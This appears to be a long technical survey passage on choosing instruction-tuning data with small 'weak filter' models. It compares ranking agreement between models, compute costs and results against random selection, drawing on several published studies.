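The effect of length on IFD could explain both the high correlation and the low overlap. Suppose an instruction raises the log-probability of a response by 6 on one model and by 9 on another. For a 5-token response, the IFD scores are 0.30 and 0.17. For a 200-token response, they are 0.97 and 0.96. Both models rank the long response far above the short one, even though the instruction's effect differs considerably between them. But the scores of long responses are so close together that small differences between the models determine their order.

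The cut-off at 1 can add to the disagreement. An example that scores 0.99 on GPT-2 ranks near the top, but if the same example scores 1.01 on LLaMA2-7B, the cut-off discards it.

More overlap doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. GPT-Neo's selections from Alpaca overlapped more with LLaMA2-7B's than GPT-2's did, but the models trained on the two selections had almost the same average winning score (1.15 and 1.14). A high rank correlation also doesn't show that a score is useful. On Alpaca, GPT-2 agreed with LLaMA2-7B more closely on perplexity (0.726) than on IFD (0.679), yet selecting by perplexity was much worse than selecting at random.

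### Shared text or shared patterns?

Li and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the agreement. One is that small and large models learn from similar text. A larger model captures more detail, but both approximate the same language, so a response that is unusual for one is likely to be unusual for the other. This would explain agreement on perplexity directly and agreement on IFD indirectly, because IFD is a ratio of two perplexities.

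The other hypothesis is that the scores reflect common patterns in the requests. When Alpaca examples are ranked by GPT-2 and by LLaMA2-7B, eight of the ten most frequent verb-object pairs are the same at the top of the two rankings, and seven of ten are the same at the bottom. But only 28% of the examples in the top 5% are the same, so the rankings agree more on which kinds of task score highly than on which examples of each kind to keep.

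No one has tested either explanation directly. The verb-object counts fit the second, but they would look much the same if similar training text caused the agreement. To test the second, researchers could compare the small and large models' rankings within a single type of task, among responses of similar length. If the correlation nearly disappeared, task type and length would explain most of it. Testing the first would require models of the same size and design trained on different text.

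GPT-Neo's results weakly support the first. The model is slightly smaller than GPT-2-XL but agrees more closely with LLaMA2-7B on all three datasets. It was trained on the Pile, which includes code, books and academic papers, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. The broader text may be closer to LLaMA2's, but GPT-Neo and GPT-2-XL also differ in other ways.

### Does the same data help small and large models?

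Two models can rank examples similarly without benefiting from the same ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested the effect of training data directly, though in pretraining rather than instruction tuning. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or arXiv articles, and the other four came from selection methods. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model low loss also gave the largest model low loss.

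Small and large models generally agreed. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the largest model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The smallest model was trained with 1/370 of the largest model's compute, and its losses correlated highly with the largest model's on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. At the level of individual questions, the correlation was high for the great majority in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but not in SQuAD.

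A small model could predict which data would help on a test even when it did poorly on that test. On HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), some small models were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses still tracked the largest model's. This is possible because loss depends on the probability of the right answer, which can change even when the model still picks a wrong one.

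These correlations come from comparing very different datasets. Replacing Wikipedia with code documentation changes a model far more than replacing one 5% selection of Alpaca with another, so even a rough small-scale test can rank the datasets correctly. Choosing individual documents is harder. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated each document's effect with models of 125 to 760 million parameters and used the estimates to select pretraining data for the largest model. All the selections beat random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, but the gains began to shrink once the estimates came from a model trained with about a quarter of the largest model's compute.

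Much smaller filters worked in experiments with image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image affects a classifier's predictions, then tested how well the estimates predicted the largest classifier's losses after training on different subsets. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 when the estimates came from the largest classifier itself and at least 0.19 when they came from smaller ones, including classifiers 1,000 times smaller. The small classifiers' estimates were therefore almost as accurate as the largest classifier's, but even the largest classifier's were not very accurate. The researchers caution that better estimation methods might depend more on model size.

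### When the filter comes from another family

Gradient-based methods may be more sensitive to the choice of filter, because they use the direction in which each example would change a particular model. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, tested this with a method that looks for varied gradients and needs no sample questions from a target task. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the information in a selection S is

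$$F(S)=\log\det\Big(I+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}g_i g_i^{\top}\Big)$$

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive constant. An example adds the most information when its gradient is large and points in a direction that the selection doesn't yet cover. Suppose α is 1 and the selection contains one example with the gradient (2, 0). Adding another with the same gradient raises F by log(9/5), or 0.59, while adding one with the gradient (0, 2) raises it by log 5, or 1.61.

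The formula gives the same value for a gradient and its opposite, so an example with the gradient (−2, 0) also adds 0.59, although it would undo the first example's effect. SPICE therefore subtracts a penalty when a gradient points against the average gradient of the examples already selected. With the default weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers the opposing example's score to 0.49. SPICE can still select such an example if it adds enough information.

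Chang and colleagues selected 10% of a pool of 97,500 examples with filters from two families. The table has a column for each target model and shows its average score on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test:

| Training data | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 50.9 |
| Full pool | 30.5 | 65.2 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 51.1 |
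| 10% chosen by Qwen2-0.5B | 31.1 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 23.6 | 51.4 |
| 10% chosen by Qwen2-7B | 30.8 | 67.2 | 78.0 | 23.4 | 51.4 |
| 10% chosen by LLaMA2-7B | 29.9 | 66.1 | 77.4 | 24.1 | 50.9 |

Qwen2-7B scored 1.1 points lower when trained on data selected by LLaMA2-7B than on data it selected itself. Size can't explain this gap, because the two filters are about equally large and Qwen2-0.5B did nearly as well as Qwen2-7B at selecting data. In a separate experiment that varied how often the filter trained on the selected data, the LLaMA2 filter was behind all three Qwen2 filters at every setting. Even so, Qwen2-7B scored higher when trained on the LLaMA2 filter's selection than on the full pool.

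Chang and colleagues conclude that small filters from the target's own family also work for targets with 70 billion parameters or more. The results for Qwen2-72B support this. It did better when trained on data selected by Qwen2-0.5B, which has less than a hundredth of its parameters, than when trained on the full pool or on the LLaMA2 filter's selection. But LLaMA2-70B did worse when trained on the LLaMA2 filter's selection than on the full pool, and no better than when left untrained. Data selected by either Qwen2 filter gave better results than the LLaMA2 filter's selection.

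The differences for the largest targets are too small to settle the question. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one more correct answer raises the three-test average by 0.2 points. The 0.5-point gap between the filters for LLaMA2-70B is equivalent to two or three more correct answers on HumanEval.

Cross-family selection has also worked well with other methods, so a shared family may help but isn't necessary. Data that LESS selected using Llama-2-7B was as good for training Mistral-7B as data selected using Mistral-7B itself, and filtering with small SmolLM models matched or beat random selection for Llama 2 7B.

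The choice of score seems to affect the selection far more than the choice of filter does. At a 10% budget, SPICE shared 64% of its examples with a similar information-based method that has no conflict penalty. It shared only 3% with IFD and about 1% with LESS, both below the 10% expected by chance.

### How training settings change the ranking

The results of training a small model on the data can also depend on its training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied this problem in pretraining, where developers often train small models on several candidate datasets to choose one for a large model. They compared 23 datasets, which differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates. Unlike most such studies, theirs tuned the large model's settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would before an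 expensive training run.

One test compared 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on DCLM, a web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Batch size and other settings affected the rankings less than learning rate did.

A formula for a single training step shows how the order can flip. With learning rate η, training gradient g, validation gradient v and a matrix H that describes the curvature of the validation loss, the loss changes by about

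$$\Delta\ell\approx-\eta\,v\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The first term is the gradient alignment that influence scores also use, and the second is the effect of curvature. Suppose the change in loss at learning rate η is −4η + 30η² for dataset A and −3η + 5η² for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B (0.037 versus about 0.030), but at 0.05, B lowers it more (about 0.138 versus 0.125).

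The proposed remedy is to train the small model with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the curvature term negligible. For language models, this rate is usually between 0.000001 and 0.00001. With standard learning rates, the dataset rankings from three small models had Spearman correlations below 0.75 with those from a tuned GPT-2-Large, and picking the dataset that looked best on the small model could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best choice. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlations rose above 0.92.

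Wang and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low learning rate preserves the ranking of two datasets in a simplified type of neural network, if the network is wide enough. For real language models, the evidence is experimental and covers target models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Khaddaj and colleagues' more favourable results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Several of Wang and colleagues' datasets are close variants of one another, and close variants are much easier to rank in the wrong order than Wikipedia and code. Subsets of a single instruction dataset are more like the close variants.

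The remedy may not carry over to instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues ranked whole datasets after a single pass through the data, while instruction tuning often takes several passes and a filter has to rank individual examples. A tiny learning rate could even make the learning percentage less useful. If every epoch changed the model only slightly and by about the same amount, each example would make roughly a third of its progress in the first of three epochs, and the score would barely distinguish one example from another. IFD avoids this problem when the filter is a pretrained model that needs no further training.

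### Fit to the target model

How well a filter works doesn't depend only on how closely it agrees with the target's own ranking. Self-filtering agrees perfectly, and with IFD it beat filtering with GPT-2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the match with the target. With the learning percentage, however, it didn't always beat a smaller filter. The target's ranking is only an estimate of which examples will help it, so a smaller model's differences from it may sometimes do no harm.

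Research on which model should write the answers also considers whether data suits the model being trained. In *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained base models on responses from many other models and found that larger, stronger models were not always better teachers. They argued that the usual measures of response quality overlook how compatible the responses are with the model that learns from them. This is a precedent for choosing a filter by its fit to the target model, but not direct evidence, because filtering doesn't change the answers.

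### What predicts agreement

Within a model family, a filter's size is a useful but inconsistent guide to how closely it agrees with the target model. Larger OPT filters agreed more closely with OPT-13B, but larger GPT-2 filters shared fewer of their top Alpaca-GPT4 examples with LLaMA2-7B. Relative size doesn't determine agreement either. OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B are both about half the size of their 13-billion-parameter targets, but their Kendall coefficients on Alpaca were 0.69 and 0.78.

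The SPICE results for Qwen2 suggest that model family may matter more for gradient-based scores. But models from the same family usually share their architecture, training text and tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible. GPT-Neo's results suggest that training text matters, but no experiment here varies it alone. Of the four properties, training settings have the clearest experimental support, because Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate while keeping the model and datasets fixed. That evidence comes from pretraining and applies only to filters that train on the data.

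A smaller model from the target's own family is therefore a reasonable first choice, especially for gradient-based selection. If the filter has to train on the data, repeating the selection at a second learning rate would show whether the ranking depends on that setting.

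## How much computation does a weak filter save?

Training on selected data has two costs: scoring the whole pool and training on the part that survives. A common rule of thumb counts 2 operations per parameter per token for a forward pass, in which a model only computes probabilities, and 6 for training, which also computes gradients. Suppose the filter has F parameters, the target has P, and the pool has T tokens. Scoring with s forward passes, then training for E epochs on a share b of the pool, costs

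$$C = 2sFT + 6EbPT$$

Training for three epochs on the full pool takes 18PT and requires no scoring. IFD requires two forward passes, the second without the instruction, so self-filtering takes at most 4PT. Training for three epochs on 5% of the pool adds 0.9PT. A filter with 124 million parameters is 1.8% the size of a 7-billion-parameter target, so using it reduces the scoring computation to about 0.07PT.

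| Training data | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0 | 18PT | 18PT |
| 5%, self-filtering by IFD | 4PT | 0.9PT | 4.9PT |
| 5%, 124-million-parameter filter | 0.07PT | 0.9PT | 0.97PT |
| 5%, random | 0 | 0.9PT | 0.9PT |

Most of the saving comes from training on less data. With three epochs of training, self-filtering cuts total computation by 73%, and using a small filter instead raises this to 95%. The small filter makes a bigger difference when training is short. With one epoch, training on the full pool takes 6PT and self-filtering reduces this to 4.3PT, a saving of only 28%, while the small filter still saves 94%.

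These calculations assume the kept examples are of average length, but IFD tends to favour long responses. If the kept examples were twice as long as average, training on them would take 1.8PT, and the total with the small filter would be 1.87PT, still about 90% less than training on the full dataset.

Reported savings sometimes exclude the computation used for scoring. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts training on the best 20% of a dataset as an 80% reduction in training operations. Its score needs one forward pass, so for a single epoch, self-filtering would take 2PT operations for scoring and 1.2PT for training, which is 47% less than the 6PT needed to train on the full dataset. The paper also used Qwen3-0.6B to select data for Qwen3-8B, which takes about a thirteenth of the scoring computation and raises the saving to 77%. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 30.20%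 after training on that data, compared with 31.34% when it selected its own.

### Measured times

The times that Li and colleagues report for filtering Alpaca don't follow the operation counts closely:

| Filter | Minutes | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IFD | 8 | 0.009 |
| ChatGPT, quality grades | 120 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA2-7B, IFD | 161 | 0.19 |
| Reward model | 1,400 | 1.6 |

LLaMA2-7B has about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but took only 20 times as long. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap or give the hardware and batch size. A likely reason is that some of the time doesn't depend on model size. If each run included about 5 minutes of fixed overhead, the remaining times would be 156 and 2.8 minutes, a ratio of 56.

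*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured one source of such overhead. Software on the main processor has to launch each operation on the graphics processor, and a small model finishes each operation so quickly that the graphics processor sits idle until the next launch. For small batches of short texts, the running time of BERT-Base, a model about the size of GPT-2, stayed constant even as the amount of arithmetic grew.

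The number of launches depends mainly on the number of layers. GPT-2 has 12 and LLaMA2-7B has 32, so if launches alone determined speed, GPT-2 would be less than three times as fast. The measured factor of 20 falls between that and 56. Larger batches should bring it closer to 56, because they give the graphics processor more work per launch. Fernandez and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 as a data filter, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

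The other two times are poor measures of computation. Rate limits slowed ChatGPT, and the reward model took far longer than a model of its size should need for one forward pass on a GPU, probably because of how the researchers ran it.

GPT-2 was the only one of the four filters to take less time than the training that followed. It also fits on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so scoring doesn't need the expensive hardware used for training.

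### Filters that need training or gradients

A filter that has to train on the pool takes much more compute than one that only runs forward passes over it. The one-epoch approximation of the learning percentage needs one epoch of training and two forward passes, or about 10FT. The full version needs three epochs and three forward passes, or 24FT. For self-filtering, that is more than the 18PT needed to train the target on the whole pool.

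With OPT-350M as the filter for OPT-13B, the two versions take about 0.27PT and 0.65PT of computation. But for small selections, Mekala and colleagues recommend a filter with at least 2.7 billion parameters, which raises these figures to 2.1PT and 5PT. Both exceed the 0.9PT needed to train on the selected 5%.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, apply the same operation counts to five measures of difficulty, all computed with the target model. Three of them require tracking the model through three epochs of training, which takes nine times as much computation as a perplexity pass. A fourth requires training two copies of the model and takes 18 times as much. Pandia and colleagues warn that this much computation can cancel the savings from training on a subset.

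S2L, which clusters loss curves, has the same problem unless its filter is small. *TRIM* (2025) compares selection methods on a pool of 270,000 examples and reports that preparing the scoring model takes 27.96 hours for S2L and 1.41 hours for methods that need only a short warm-up. The comparison assumes that every method uses the same scoring model, so it leaves out the main way S2L reduces computation, which is to use a smaller one. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with Pythia-70M would cut the number of operations by a factor of 100.

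Even a small filter takes a lot of computation if developers keep retraining it. *DAiSy* (2026) gives the example of MATES, a pretraining method that repeatedly tunes a small BERT model to select documents for the next stage. Tuning the BERT model and scoring documents took 37.0 of the 66.5 GPU-hours, more than pretraining the main model.

Computing gradients takes even more computation. LESS computes a gradient for every example on four saved copies of the filter, at about 6FT per copy, and its warm-up adds 1.2FT. The total is roughly 25FT, so self-filtering with LESS takes more computation than training for three epochs on the full pool. With a 135-million-parameter filter and a 7-billion-parameter target, the total falls to about 0.5PT, although *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* found that not every small model selects well. The compressed filters of Chen and colleagues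 save less, cutting the time for self-filtering roughly in half.

### Selection under a fixed compute budget

Most papers compare methods at the same number of selected examples, which favours those whose scores take a lot of computation. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) instead compared each method's accuracy for the same total computation, including scoring. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of 95.7 million tokens, and evaluated them on MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

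Besides random selection, they tried four methods that look for data relevant to a task. BM25 matches words with the task's sample questions, and an embedding method compares meanings using a model with 220 million parameters. The perplexity method first tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on the sample questions, then keeps examples with high or middling perplexity. The fourth method was LESS, also with a 7-billion-parameter filter. Their operation counts imply the following scoring costs, as a share of the cost of training each target on the full pool for one epoch:

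| Method | 7B target | 13B target | 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embeddings | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

The figure for LESS may be too low. Yin and Rush estimated it from published running times, but counting gradients on four copies gives about 420% for the 7B target.

With the number of training examples fixed, LESS selected the best data, followed by perplexity. With total computation fixed, BM25 and embeddings did better for targets of 7 and 13 billion parameters, because the gains from perplexity and LESS didn't justify their extra computation. For the 70-billion-parameter target, perplexity and LESS overtook BM25 and embeddings once the budget exceeded 5% of the pool.

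Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity pays when the target is at least 5 times as large as the filter, and gradients when it is at least 10 times as large. To get these ratios, they fitted a curve to the results for smaller targets:

$$A(k)=A_0+(A_{max}-A_0)\left(1-e^{-\lambda C(k)/C_{full}}\right)$$

Here A(k) is the accuracy after training on k examples, A₀ is the accuracy with no training, and A_max is the highest attainable accuracy. C(k) is the total computation including scoring, C_full is the computation needed for the full pool, and λ measures how quickly a method's accuracy rises with computation. Accuracy rises more slowly as computation increases.

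The ratios are rough. Because C(k) includes scoring, the formula predicts a gain even for a target that has trained on nothing. In the experiments, both methods lost when the target was about twice the filter's size and won when it was ten times as large, but no sizes in between were tested.

LLaMA2-7B is 56 times the size of GPT-2, which is far beyond either ratio. But Yin and Rush never used a filter with fewer than 7 billion parameters for perplexity or LESS, so their results don't show whether a filter as small as GPT-2 selects well enough. They also didn't test IFD, and they trained for only one epoch. With three epochs, scoring would take a third as much compute relative to full training, which would help the compute-heavy methods.

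### Using the scores more than once

Scoring only has to be done once if several training runs can share the results. IFD scores don't depend on a particular task, so developers can reuse them for different selection budgets, training settings and target models. Over ten runs on 5% of the pool, self-filtering uses 1.3PT of compute per run (0.4PT for scoring and 0.9PT for training), compared with 0.91PT for the 124-million-parameter filter. The weak filter therefore saves only about 30%, whereas for a single run self-filtering used five times as much compute. If the ten runs all train the same target, self-filtering may be worth the extra compute, because LLaMA2-7B's own selections from Alpaca were better than GPT-2's.

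LESS's stored gradients are reusable too. Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks must share them before LESS with a 7-billion-parameter filter is competitive at a fixed compute budget. On MMLU, with a 7-billion-parameter target model, LESS needed 10 tasks to match the best methods that use less compute and 20 to beat them. With a 13-billion-parameter target, it needed 5 and 10.

*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports an even larger imbalance between selection and training compute for another gradient-based method. The warm-up took about 304 GPU-hours and computing the gradients took 48, while training on the selected data took 32. Each further selection from the stored gradients takes under an hour. Even if a dozen tasks share the warm-up and gradients, selection averages about 30 GPU-hours per task, roughly as much as the training.

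A trained selector can use far less computation. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects data for models that handle both images and text, needed 0.68 GPU-hours to train its selector and choose from 625,000 examples. Selecting from the same pool again took 0.18 GPU-hours, and selecting from two smaller pools took 0.05 each. *OnceSelect* also trained three target models on a single selection of 15% of the data. Two performed better than when trained on the full pool, and the third reached 99.9% of its full-data performance.

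### When more data is the better buy

The computation used for scoring could instead be used to train on more examples. Random selection needs no scoring, so the 4.9PT for self-filtering 5% of the pool is enough to train for three epochs on a random 27%. On Alpaca, that is about 14,000 examples instead of 2,600. The 0.97PT for the 124-million-parameter filter is enough for a random 5.4%, or about 2,800 examples. A weak filter's selection therefore only has to beat a slightly larger random sample, which is a much easier test than the one for self-filtering.

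The test is harder to pass when developers keep only a tiny part of the pool, because scoring takes the same compute however few examples they keep. If they keep 0.1% of a large pool, training takes 0.018PT, but scoring with the same small filter still takes 0.07PT. With that total compute, they could instead train on a random sample five times as large as the selection. Scoring only a random part of the pool would take less compute but give the filter fewer examples to choose from.

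Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested the trade-off on image classifiers. They counted selection time in the budget and let each method use its best combination of subset size and training length. Across 16 budgets on two datasets, either random sampling or training on the full dataset always performed best. On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours for selection and training combined, a shortened run on all the data reached 66.17% accuracy and a random subset reached 65.83%. Herding, which picks images that represent the average of each class, reached 64.12% after 5.45 hours of selection.

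We can learn less about weak filters from these results because Liu and Han used selectors with the same architecture as the target. Using less compute for scoring wouldn't always have helped, though. When they set Herding's selection compute to zero, the best method at each of the 16 budgets stayed the same.

Training on more data is a poor substitute for data selection when much of the pool is irrelevant to the task. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on a pool of worked reasoning examples and tested it on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. The model scored 47.45 after training on the full pool, 51.43 after training on a random subset, and 62.63 after training on data that LESS selected. Using the scoring compute to train on more of that pool would probably have made the model worse.

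## Does weak filtering beat choosing at random?

Papers on data selection often report that a model trained on a small selected subset beats one trained on the full dataset, but a random subset can do this too. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained Qwen2-7B on five random samples of 10,000 examples from OpenHermes2.5, a pool of over a million. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the five models scored between 81.65 and 83.47, while a model trained on the whole pool scored 80.12. A method that selected 1% of this pool could therefore have beaten the full dataset on GSM8K without choosing examples any better than chance.

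Beating the full dataset is weak evidence that a filter chooses good examples, because training on less data may help by itself. A random subset of the same size keeps the number of examples fixed, so any reliable difference comes from which examples the filter chose.

The comparison also needs the model's score before instruction tuning, because every training set may lower it. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the untuned Qwen2-7B scored 70.20 and the untuned Llama3-8B scored 65.30. Every model that Xia and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples or on a full pool scored lower than its untuned version. With one selection method, Qwen2-7B scored 68.90, which beat the full pool and matched the best random sample but was still 1.30 points below the untuned model.

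### Ten thousand examples from a million

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on OpenHermes2.5 and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT. Two of the methods were LESS and IFD. The others were:

- SelectIT, in which a model rates each example and the score takes its confidence into account
- cross-entropy, which prefers examples with a high total loss
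- DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the examples least like those already selected
- ZIP, which uses data compression to find examples with little repetition

Each method selected 10,000 examples. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, academic knowledge and instruction following:

| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes2.5 | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes2.5 | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
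|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.90 | 43.24 | 52.90 | 43.24 |
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |
| Random, mean of five | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
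| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |

Five of the 24 selections beat the best of the five random samples. Chance would produce about four, because a sixth random sample would beat the other five one time in six. But ten selections did worse than the worst random sample, so these methods hurt more often than they helped.

DiverseEvol and ZIP, which both select for variety, account for four of the five wins. Xia and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality at this scale. To test this, they grouped OpenHermes2.5 into clusters and applied the other four methods within each cluster. Clustering raised the average for cross-entropy by 3.2 points on Qwen2-7B and 4.9 on Llama3-8B, but all eight averages, one for each method on each model, stayed below the mean for random selection.

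The researchers also report that no method was significantly better than random, but their significance tests are weak evidence for this. The tests seem to pool scores from all the benchmarks. Those scores range from the 30s to the 80s, so the tests would probably miss a consistent gain of two points. The spread of the random samples is more informative.

The experiment is also an unfair test of LESS, which needs sample questions from a particular task. Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead, so its scores measured how closely an example resembled the pool as a whole.

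### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated methods that select data using sample questions from each test. They collected 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tulu 2, an open instruction dataset, and used Llama 2 7B as the target model. They used two random baselines, one sampling from the whole pool and the other sampling equally from each source. The difference matters because two large collections make up most of the pool.

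Their own method, RDS+, runs the target model on a candidate and on the sample questions, then compares the model's internal representations of them. They also tried two separate embedding models: GTR-base, a small model that Yin and Rush also used, and NV-Embed-v2, which led a public ranking of such models at the time. In the first two columns below, each test has its own selection and its own trained model. In the last, a single model takes all seven tests. The scores are averages over the tests:

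| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
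| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and both perplexity methods scored below random selection in every column, but IFD's average combines very different results across benchmarks. With 326,000 examples, the IFD model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, compared with 43.2 for the balanced random sample. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, it scored 17.0, while the random sample scored 87.9. This fits IFD's preference for long responses. It also suggests that GPT-2's advantage over random selection in *Superfiltering* may be real but limited to open-ended requests.

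IFD and the perplexity methods also did worse when they had more examples to choose from. Selecting 10,000 examples means taking 5% of the smaller pool but less than 0.2% of the larger one. A likely reason is that the very top of a ranking contains more examples that score highly because they are odd or faulty. Weak filters may be especially vulnerable to this, since small and large models agree least about the top of the ranking.

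RDS+ beat both random baselines in every column. Training on the 326,000 examples it selected, about 6% of the pool, gave almost the same average score as training on all 5.8 million (50.9 against 50.8). However, when the compute for scoring is included, RDS+ was more efficient than random selection only when selecting about that many examples or more. By the usual operation counts, scoring the pool takes about three times as much compute as training for two epochs on 326,000 examples of average length. With a filter a tenth the size, scoring would take about a third as much compute as that training. Ivison and colleagues report that smaller models, even from other families, also worked well for RDS+, though not as well as larger ones.

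A repeat of the test used Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, built from the sources of Tulu 3. RDS+ had a smaller advantage over random sampling this time. With 939,000 examples, it averaged 76.1, and the two random samples averaged 74.6 and 74.7. The official Tulu 3 mixture, which its developers had curated, averaged 73.3, below both random samples.

The choice of sample questions mattered more than the choice between RDS+ and random selection. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the test-specific questions with those from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, the average on the Tulu 3 pool fell to 67.3. The resulting model had the highest AlpacaEval score of the group, but it scored 66.3 on SQuAD, 21 points below the model trained on the balanced random sample. On the Tulu 2 pool, the same substitution lowered the average by only half a point.

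### Small budgets and newer models

Task-specific selection has a clearer advantage at small budgets. In its main experiments, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* compares random selection with three measures of similarity to the task's sample questions: gradients from LESS, internal representations from RDS+, and GTR-base embeddings. The pool, tasks and budgets (500 to 10,000 examples) are the same as in its test of small filters.

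Selecting data by gradients gave Llama 2 7B the lowest loss on the sample questions for all five tasks. It also gave the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random selection often did worse than the other methods at low budgets. At larger budgets it caught up with many of them, and on the programming test it was competitive with all of them. RDS+ and the embeddings sometimes led to a higher loss on the sample questions than random selection.

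A limited supply of relevant examples would explain why the gains shrink. Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 examples help with a task. With a budget of 1,000, a perfect filter selects 1,000 useful examples, while a random sample contains about 10. With a budget of 10,000, the filter selects all 2,000 useful examples but also includes 8,000 others, while a random sample contains about 100. The filter goes from selecting 100 times as many useful examples as random sampling to selecting 20 times as many.

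The paper also offers a theorem. Let B be the budget and let W be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set have to move, on average, to match another set. If S is the subset closest to the sample questions Q, and P is the pool, then with high probability

$$L_{\text{random}}-L_{S}\le C\left(c_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}}+W(P,Q)+W(S,Q)\right)$$

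Here L is the loss on the task, d is the dimension of the data's representation, Δ is the width of the pool, δ sets the confidence level, and C and c_d are constants. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows, so the largest possible advantage over random selection shrinks too.

This agrees with the direction of the results but doesn't explain their size. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers the first term by less than 0.04%. The last two terms don't disappear at large budgets. The theorem also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have.

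The researchers repeated the experiments with newer models, including Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned Qwen3 4B scored higher than the versions trained on selected examples. The model may have had little left to learn from the pool, or its pretraining text may have included some of the test questions.

The results also depended on the pool, so a method that does best on one pool needs to be tested again on another. With 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection with more mathematics and code, RDS+ and the embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and the programming test. LESS stayed ahead on TyDiQA, and random selection was again competitive at the higher budgets.

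### What these tests say about weak filters

Most methods in these comparisons used the target model, or a version of it, as the filter. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the only smaller language model was Qwen2-1.5B, which helped Qwen2-7B compute the SelectIT scores. SelectIT weights each model by its size, so the smaller one contributed only about 18% of the score. ZIP, which uses no language model and is in that sense an even weaker filter, was among the best methods on WildChat.

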